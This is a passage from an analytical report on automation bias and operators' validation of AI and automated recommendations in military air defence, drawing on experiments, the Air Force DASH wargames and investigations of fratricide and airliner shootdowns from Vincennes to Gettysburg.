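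The regression gives this explanation little support. Neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for both. Other traits of the cadets, such as their motivation or interest in military aircraft, may matter more.

Skill at the task is one possible explanation. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take a second opinion, so some of the public's measured automation bias was probably sensible. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

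The cadets differed from the public in another way. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser came with a description as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The public's rates hardly changed with either. (These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary of the data, for reasons that Kahn and colleagues do not explain, so the ratio between them is safer to use than the rates themselves.)

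Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. That is true of the response as a general habit, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the label to which the cadets gave extra weight had no bearing on accuracy. An operator who responds to evidence of testing will also respond to a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing.

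### Answering before the advice appears

The cadets had to classify each aircraft before they saw any advice. A one-click console shows the recommendation first and doesn't require the operator to form an independent view. The cadets' procedure is closer to the Dutch naval system, where operators also make their own assessment.

This difference probably matters a great deal. Someone who has just studied the wing and the tail has already done the validation, and changing the answer means admitting a mistake. Skitka's students, who could follow the monitoring aid without first giving their own answer, followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the order of events, but quoting the 8.3% as an estimate for one-click recommendations assumes that the order has no effect.

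The 8.3% also leaves out cases in which the AI's wrong advice matched a participant's own mistake. Suppose that cadets got 23% of their first answers wrong, as in practice. If the AI was wrong too, its answer matched theirs, and they had no reason to reconsider. Together with the 8% who switched from a right answer to a wrong one, this means the cadets would have ended up with the wrong identity in about 31% of the trials with wrong advice. In a real control room, those 23% would have the same consequences as any other wrong identification, but a one-click console would record them as accepted recommendations.

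The experiment could not measure omission errors, which are the things people miss when an AI gives no advice, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Some people change their minds without any advice, but participants could not revise their answers in the control trials, so there is no way to tell how many revisions would have happened anyway.

The AI's error rate and the participants' workload also differed from those in a control room. The AI was wrong in about half of the trials, and participants got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they had no run of good advice to make them complacent. The short time limits were meant to make the task harder, but participants had no other tasks, and the results include no measure of workload.

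The two groups were also tested three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, since recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI, and they doubt that most people's understanding of AI has changed much. That seems too confident. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and hundreds of millions of people have since had an AI give them a fluent wrong answer. A public sample from 2025 might have been more sceptical, or more used to accepting an AI's answers. Testing both groups in the same year would have removed this uncertainty.

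### When officers distrust the machine

A larger study with military participants points towards algorithm aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

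Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is valuable evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to a machine. However, people could approve the AI's proposals less often than a human analyst's and still approve nearly all of both without examining them.

It is also hard to judge whether the extra information helped. More detail raised approval of the AI's proposals to the level for human analysts' proposals, which is an improvement only if the AI's proposals deserved approval. The abstract also reports that participants evaluated the proposals more thoughtfully. Showing that this protects anyone would require evidence that participants who had the details approved more good strikes and fewer bad ones.

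Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied the attitudes of more senior people. In October 2023, he surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, in which the researcher describes hypothetical systems with randomly varied features and measures how much each feature changes people's answers. One version, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, varied nine attributes, including how a military uses the system, for what outcome and with what oversight.

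Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members were generally doubtful about working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how well it was regulated. Lushenko also found that officers may support adopting a system they do not trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that trust in AI for strategic decisions also depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

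These surveys help predict which systems officers will accept into service. They are much weaker evidence about what an operator will do at a console, because people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour, as it did among Skitka's students.

Advice may also have no effect because people don't attend to it. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra put participants in simulated battlefield scenarios where they had to decide whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes the technology they tested, which detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. A later article, *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, discusses the surprising possibility that such tools make little difference either way, because users may not take much notice of them. Operators could plausibly overlook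 a label in a busy picture, but they seem less likely to overlook a one-click recommendation, since they have to respond to it to get the work done.

### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials put professionals under a more realistic load. An experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base runs them in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, and each lasts about two weeks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Battle managers first work through a simulated operation with the tools they use at home. Software teams watch them, write an AI tool for one decision, and improve it between test runs with the battle managers' help. The battle managers then work through similar scenarios with the tool.

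Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the aim was for cognitive load "to shift from the human to the computer". The three experiments in 2025 covered successive parts of the job.

| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which actions are possible against an object | Which weapon or other means to use | How to carry the whole action out |
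| Software teams | 4 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military |
| Speed | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Up to 90% faster than people |
| Output | 3 times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Several courses of action, in under a minute |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's | Best system 97% valid, people 48% |

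The figures for DASH 1 come from a comparison of US and Canadian battle managers working with and without the tools. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports the comparison in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). Because the runs without tools always came first, the teams had more practice by the time they used the software. The scenarios were similar but not identical, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a seven-fold gain, but it may well explain some.

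DASH 2 comes closest to the weapon assignment problem in air defence. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the software read each task and produced a ranked list of aircraft, missiles and other means, often with reasons for the ranking. The operator chose from the list, which is level 3 on the scale of automation. Some options involved Army, Navy or space systems that the battle managers knew little about. One sergeant welcomed the reminder that such options existed, but said he lacked the training to make full use of them. Without that training, an operator may find it hard to reject a bad proposal.

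The published speeds for DASH 2 are difficult to reconcile. DefenseScoop quotes Ohlund as saying the machines were 16 times faster, while an airman estimated that the process had taken about 10 minutes by hand. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says the machine took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120. He also says the machine produced ten options to the people's three, far short of 30 times as many. The officers may have been describing different vendors or different stages of the process. The time the software takes to generate a list also excludes the time a team needs to make a decision with it.

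### Validating 6,000 options an hour

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour. Each vendor therefore produced about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. With three minutes per problem, an operator who needs 20 seconds to check a solution could check nine of the 300.

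If software makes the same proportion of errors as people but produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many invalid ones, so a similar error rate is less reassuring than it sounds. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. In a list of 300 options, that fix would have reduced the number of invalid ones from about 90 to fewer than 30.

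The operator needs only one good option, and can work down the list from the top until one passes instead of checking all 300. Suppose that each check takes 20 seconds, catches 80% of invalid options and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones, as in the illustrative half-hour at the console. Suppose also that the options at the top are no better or worse than the rest, and that one option's faults are unrelated to another's.

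| Share of options that are valid | Invalid choices in 20 problems, no checking | Invalid choices in 20 problems, with checking | Average checking time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 1.7 | 28 seconds |
| 90% | 2 | 0.5 | 23 seconds |

With three minutes per problem, this operator has plenty of time. Even if each check took two minutes, the average total checking time would just about fit within those three minutes when 70% of the options are valid. The large number of options alone does not make validation impossible. The Air Force has not published the most important figure, which is how often the top-ranked option was valid.

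The assumption that faults are unrelated is the weakest part of this calculation. Claude's example of a bad recommendation was using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit, told DefenseScoop that some of the tools' decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data, which a human would consider automatically. Software without that data may make the same mistake with several infrared weapons and put them all at the top of its list. An operator who remembers the weather can reject them all at once, but will otherwise approve the first. Reading the software's reasons carefully wouldn't help, because they don't include the weather.

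Operators also probably cannot check a complicated assignment properly in 20 seconds. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a harder task may need two weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. If working this out by hand takes 10 to 16 minutes, confirming that every part is available and suitable could easily take more than two minutes. Operators would then have to limit their checks to the parts most likely to be wrong, and they would need some idea of which parts those are.

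### When the planner is better than the checker

In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action for tasks such as carrying out an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce their courses of action, and that 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best AI system reached 97%.

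The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, for several reasons Ohlund gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Some participants were quite junior, including an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people tended to forget or misremember under pressure. The company with the 97% system had carefully converted all of it into a form its software could use. The 97% is also the best result among several systems, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

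Even with these caveats, the result raises the question of how well people can judge a plan that is very probably right if they would get about half of the plans wrong by themselves. If three of 100 plans are invalid, a reviewer who catches 80% of the invalid plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones will stop two or three bad plans and about five good ones. A less capable reviewer, who catches half of the invalid plans and wrongly rejects 20% of the valid ones, will stop one or two bad plans and about 19 good ones.

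A person still has reason to review what the 97% system proposes, because recognising a fault is often easier than planning without one, and a reviewer can look up a missile's range instead of remembering it. The reviewer may also know things that were not in the briefing. In DASH 3, organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the experiment did not fully test the software on the problem that had caused trouble in DASH 2. Henley reports that the team saw no hallucinations (outputs that an AI has made up), but a plan can be unworkable even if nothing in it is invented.

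The operators' comments suggest that they did read the plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Operators have to understand such a plan before they can finish it. Nguyen also said that working with the tools had increased her trust in them. As the software improves and the plans need less finishing, operators will have less reason to read them closely, and no DASH result so far shows what they will do then.

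In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund expects a later stage in which the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, while the human will "just make some final decisions".

### The 2026 experiments and the missing workload scores

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH, in which the "M" stands for "multi". One tool identified possible actions, a second matched weapons to them and a third built the courses of action. The three tools in each run came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle managers.

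Linking tools in this way can compound their errors. If each of the three steps is valid 90% of the time and the faults are independent, only 73% of finished plans are valid throughout. If each step is valid 97% of the time, 91% are. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake, but it might also build a convincing plan around it. The operator reviewing the finished plan has to consider all three steps.

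Captain Adam Sochia gave the most concrete account of the benefit in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and with the tool they completed five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per task, which leaves much more time for checking than three minutes did. The team used the time saved to complete more tasks. Part of the improvement may come from a week of practice. The operators were also ordered to look for faults in the software and report them to the developers sitting behind them, so they were probably more critical than a crew on an ordinary shift.

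The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force unit that studies how people perform in military jobs, measured workload in DASH 2, according to the Department of War, but the published account gives no scores. The next DASH experiment took place in July 2026, and a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows researchers analysing operators' workload data. In Henley's article of the same title, Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part of the experiment, says that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. She may be right, but the article gives no figures for how much capacity the tools freed or what the operators did with it.

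*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports workload scores for a related job, but only when done by hand. Four analysts wrote a report on an electronic target and then completed the NASA-TLX on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated mental demand at 6.0, effort at 5.0 and overall workload at 4.2. The paper argues from these scores that an AI that searches the relevant doctrine could reduce mental demand and effort. The job is demanding enough for help to be welcome, but to test whether the AI helps, the same analysts would have to rate the job again after using it, including the time they spend checking its answers.

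## What accident investigations found at air-defence consoles

Real systems and crews make wrong identifications in war, where researchers can't plant them, and the worst ones lead to investigations. Investigators can sometimes establish what a console displayed, what each person did and how many seconds they had. The stakes are also real, unlike in a simulator. None of the crews described here had software that drafts a whole course of action. The closest thing they had to a one-click recommendation was a symbol on a Patriot screen indicating that a missile was coming at them.

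### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system, which connects its radar, displays and missiles, recorded the aircraft's path and the operators' button presses on tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these tapes with the crew's testimony. It contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments by two higher-ranking officers, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

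Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civil and a military airfield. The ship's radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and about two minutes later the ship began sending radio warnings, which nobody answered. By then or a minute later, crew members were calling it an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off because it was not emitting radar signals that would confirm the threat. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire.

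Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and that decision. Rogers knew about the possible threat for roughly the last four minutes and spent most of that time directing the gun battle. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

| | What the system recorded or could show | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending fast as it came close |
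| Identification reply | A code in the mode that airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Off its route and turning to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Aegis could not determine this | F-14 |

The military code was a real signal, but it probably came from another aircraft. An operator had aimed a separate query device at the area around the airfield. The device did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so someone had to adjust the range by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The device picked up the code only once or twice, early in the flight.

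### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the Vincennes crew had no correct identification to reject. Some accounts say they overruled one, which would have been a serious case of algorithm aversion. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The track's first label was "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew changed this to F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but no one else questioned the label.

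Crew members disregarded correct data. The man who reported the descent had a small readout at his console that must have shown the altitude rising, and the captain's chief air-defence adviser had one directly in front of him. The adviser heard increasingly agitated reports from a colleague, did not look at his own readout and told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was descending. He later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, although the inquiry could not tell whether each had reached that view independently.

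The adviser trusted colleagues rather than a machine, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. The computer may still have made matters worse. Crist wrote that once an operator had entered the aircraft as an F-14, the entry formed a "positive, authoritative identification". A guess based on one brief signal was now in the ship's own records, and the people who used it had little reason to ask where it came from.

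Reading the altitude would have taken the adviser only a second or two. But the four large screens that the senior officers relied on could not show altitude in real time, so the officers had to look away from the tactical picture to find it. Rogers thought his operators read their readouts better than he read his own, so he did not normally use it, and his attention was on the gunboats.

Rogers also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. This resembles management by exception, except that subordinates, rather than software, act by default. To strengthen air defence, he had moved the officer most experienced in it to the seat beside him. A less experienced officer took the vacated post, and Crist thought this had removed a double check on reports from the consoles.

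Evidence from outside the ship would not have settled the aircraft's identity either. A message to US ships listed Flight 655 for 06:20 Greenwich time on Sundays, but the flight left 27 minutes late. It was also three or four miles from the centre of its corridor, which was well within the limits but seemed unusual to Rogers for an airliner.

Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while the inquiry lists only eight F-14 patrols from there in the preceding week or so. On those figures alone, an aircraft taking off was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. But the gun battle made a military flight more likely than usual, and ignoring an attacker would have been very dangerous.

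Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had several other reasons to suspect it. They had the same testimony and the same tapes, which could show what was on a readout but not what would have happened if someone had read it.

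Crowe rightly wrote that a crew cannot double-check every piece of data during combat. He wanted officers to confirm the most important reports, such as one received just before firing that an aircraft has suddenly begun to descend. He also suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The altitude plot in the later TADMUS aid met the same need.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

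Early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They queried it with the identification system, got no reply and launched a missile.

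The British summary of this Patriot shootdown says that the crew had "about one minute" and launched a missile. Many retellings of the Patriot shootdowns instead say that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. The summary does say that the battery was operating autonomously, but this means that it was working apart from its battalion, with permission to fire in self-defence. The summary does not specify the firing mode.

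The Patriot crew queried the Tornado before firing and got no reply. But the Patriot computer had already used an earlier missing reply, along with the flight path and other characteristics, to classify the track. The crew's query therefore added little to what they already knew from the symbol, although checking the same evidence twice can feel like confirmation.

The battery crew could not easily check the console's recommendation against separate evidence. Coalition aircraft used two identification codes, one encrypted and one unencrypted, and the battery had not loaded the unencrypted ones, which the inquiry listed as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have prevented the accident, because the Tornado most likely failed to respond after a power failure that its aircrew could not see, and this could have disabled both codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on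 its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought they would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

The crew could also have waited. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But it is frightening to wait to see whether a warning of an incoming missile is false, particularly for a crew that, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

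A better classification rule would have spared the crew this decision. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had also followed the rules of engagement, so punishing them for carelessness would not have fixed the main problems.

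### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system was in automatic firing mode, but its launchers were on standby. When the false missile track appeared, a headquarters officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

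On this account, the crew did not intend their last input before the launch as approval. They had made the weapon able to fire, and it then fired by default. The term "ten-second veto" also describes this case poorly, because people who think they are only preparing to fire have no reason to look for something to veto.

The two accidents point to different problems at the console. The operators in the Tornado accident needed independent evidence about the track. Those in the second accident needed to know what their next input would do, which depended on a setting they were apparently no longer aware of. More evidence about the track might also have prevented the second accident, as might a plain warning that making the launchers ready would start an engagement.

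### Drills, trust and the 18% figure

After the war, a senior Army commander asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and their "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley and colleagues largely agreed with him, but they blamed the system's design and the Army's training more than the individual operators. They thought the Army had automated the engagement process without working out what operators would need to supervise it. The Army had then trained them mostly in fixed drills, they argued, even though supervising a machine requires judgement about cases that don't fit the drills.

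The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. If every missile symbol in a drill stands for a real missile, crews get better at firing but have no practice at doubting the symbol. Practice with false alarms might help somewhat, as training about the aid's errors did for Skitka's crews.

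"Unwarranted trust" describes the crew that shot down the Tornado better than "lack of vigilance", because they had learned to treat the computer's classification as good enough to kill on. "Lack of vigilance" seems a poor description because they noticed the track, queried it and acted within about a minute. Watching the screen more intently would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or delivered the missing radio equipment.

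Hawley also calculated that two of the eleven Patriot engagements in the war's main combat phase, or 18%, were fratricides. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. With so few engagements, 18% is a very uncertain estimate of Patriot's underlying fratricide rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

The 18% is the share of targets that turned out to be friendly. A pilot would care more about the chance that Patriot fires at a friendly aircraft. A Defense Science Board task force that reported on Patriot's performance in 2005 counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because there were so few missiles. To limit Patriot to one mistaken engagement for every nine real missiles, the software and crew together could fire at no more than one sortie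 in 41,000. A classifier could perform extremely well in testing and still not meet that limit.

The 18% also doesn't measure how well the crews checked. Suppose the computers had classified another 20 friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews had held fire each time. They would then have caught 20 of 22 wrong classifications, or 91%. If there were no such cases, they caught neither of the two. The number of fratricides and the number of engagements would be the same either way.

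### Patriot and Aegis

Some analysts think the services' attitudes to automation explain part of Patriot's record. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and its automatic mode is management by exception. CSET describes an Army approach that relied more on the system than on its operators, who were there mainly to support it. Aegis can also fire automatically, but the Navy relies more on human judgment. A ship's officers decide in advance which kinds of track the system may engage and how much human action each engagement requires, and the captain remains responsible for those settings. CSET considers the Navy's approach better protection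 against automation bias.

Crews using similar technology can have very different habits. In the Tornado case, if the crew launched the missile themselves, as the British summary describes, they had a decision to make, but their training had largely determined it. Switching Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode does little if operators learn to approve whatever the system shows.

The Navy's record is a serious objection to treating Aegis as the safer model. The Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and another Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter in 2024. In both cases a captain decided to fire. Giving people more control reduces the risk that a wrong classification by the software leads directly to a launch. It also makes the decision depend more on what crew members tell each other, and the worst errors on Vincennes were in those reports.

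The systems also had different jobs. Patriot was in Kuwait largely to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for discussion, so some of the Army's reliance on automation was a reasonable response to the threat. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked and the number of real attacks it faced, and a handful of accidents can't provide those figures.

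### Flight PS752, 8 January 2020

The loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is a reason for caution before concluding from these cases that software should not classify aircraft. An Iranian air-defence unit shot the airliner down soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases used by US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

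Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board reported in 2021 that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north. Every bearing it showed was therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the city's airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator judged it a threat and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired a missile without the required permission, and a second about half a minute later. A senior Iranian commander said soon after the accident that the operator had had ten seconds to decide.

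The launcher had its own radar and computers, but on this account people classified the target and chose to fire without a software recommendation. As in the Tornado case, the crew expected an attack, had poor contact with headquarters and saw what looked like a threat coming towards them. So expecting an attack and lacking a second source can be enough to cause such a mistake, even without an automated classification. The interface still contributed to the Tornado accident, because a false symbol gave that crew their reason to fire.

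The misaligned launcher is also a good example of a fault that an operator can't find by checking the display more carefully, because everything on it would have been consistent but wrong. Some caution is needed because Iran was investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian government forensic team, reporting later in 2021, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but criticised Iran for leaving important questions unanswered.

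### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

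On Gettysburg, both jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces had been firing from Yemen. The crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two systems should have corrected these errors, but the identification system had been failing intermittently, and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.

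According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were on their way back and did not know about the identification fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

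The fault, which the watch didn't know about, made a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. As an illustration, suppose a friendly jet's reply reaches the console 99% of the time when everything works, and a missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault lets only half of the replies through, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and an operator who doesn't know about the fault would treat it as 50 times stronger evidence than it is. On Vincennes, the readout was right, but nobody in command looked at it. On Gettysburg, even an operator who looked carefully could have been misled, so the most valuable check would have been on the identification system itself.

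The mistake became apparent almost at once. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols where a missile was supposed to be. Yet the group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute or two, so even a prompt order might not have stopped the second. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

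The investigation concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, but also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. This standard is demanding because investigators had months to put together information that, on the night, was spread among faulty systems, a departing watch and other units. The captain later lost his command.

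U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human factors. It cites too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough when they thought something was wrong. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But officials told TWZ and other outlets that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. If the software needed that much repair, better teamwork was probably only part of the remedy.

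The published accounts don't include the firing mode or whether Aegis proposed the engagements, so the case is weak evidence about one-click recommendations. It is much stronger evidence that operators need to know when the data behind a label has stopped arriving.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, announced the most recent large case in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. The case may not involve a console. CENTCOM said that the cause was under investigation.

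Early reports assumed that ground-based missiles were responsible. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. In June, Aydogan's *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* (2026) relayed a report from the publication The High Side that also blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. CENTCOM would not comment on the pilot story. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cited only CENTCOM's friendly-fire announcement for the three losses and gave no official findings on the cause.

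If the reports about the pilot are right, the case of the three F-15Es was an air-to-air mistake. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports another, in which an American jet was lost on 4 December to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A fighter pilot has different displays from a console operator and can sometimes see the target. Until investigators publish what the Kuwaiti side saw and did, the F-15E case can't count as evidence for or against any console design.

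### The engagements nobody investigated

Accident investigations start from a bad outcome, and one accident can contribute to the next. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors after the ship failed to defend itself. The Navy then gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Less than fourteen months after the attack on Stark, USS Vincennes destroyed an airliner. An investigator who looked only at Stark would want crews to fire on weaker evidence than one who looked only at Vincennes, so the two accidents provide very little guidance on where the threshold should be.

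Correct decisions are documented far less. The day before Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening, and the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry covers this in one sentence. The air traffic centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week of July 1988. Even issuing a warning, the cautious option, could be dangerous. In June 1988, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an airliner that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested.

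Hindsight also makes validation look easier than it was. An operator can read an altitude in a second if he already knows that altitude is the number to check. The adviser on Vincennes also had to consider a speed, a route, an identification code and a stream of voice reports, during a gun battle in a ship turning hard at 30 knots. Investigators know which item was wrong and can ask why he didn't check it. It is fairer to ask whether he had time to check everything that might have been wrong, and in the last half-minute he almost certainly did not.

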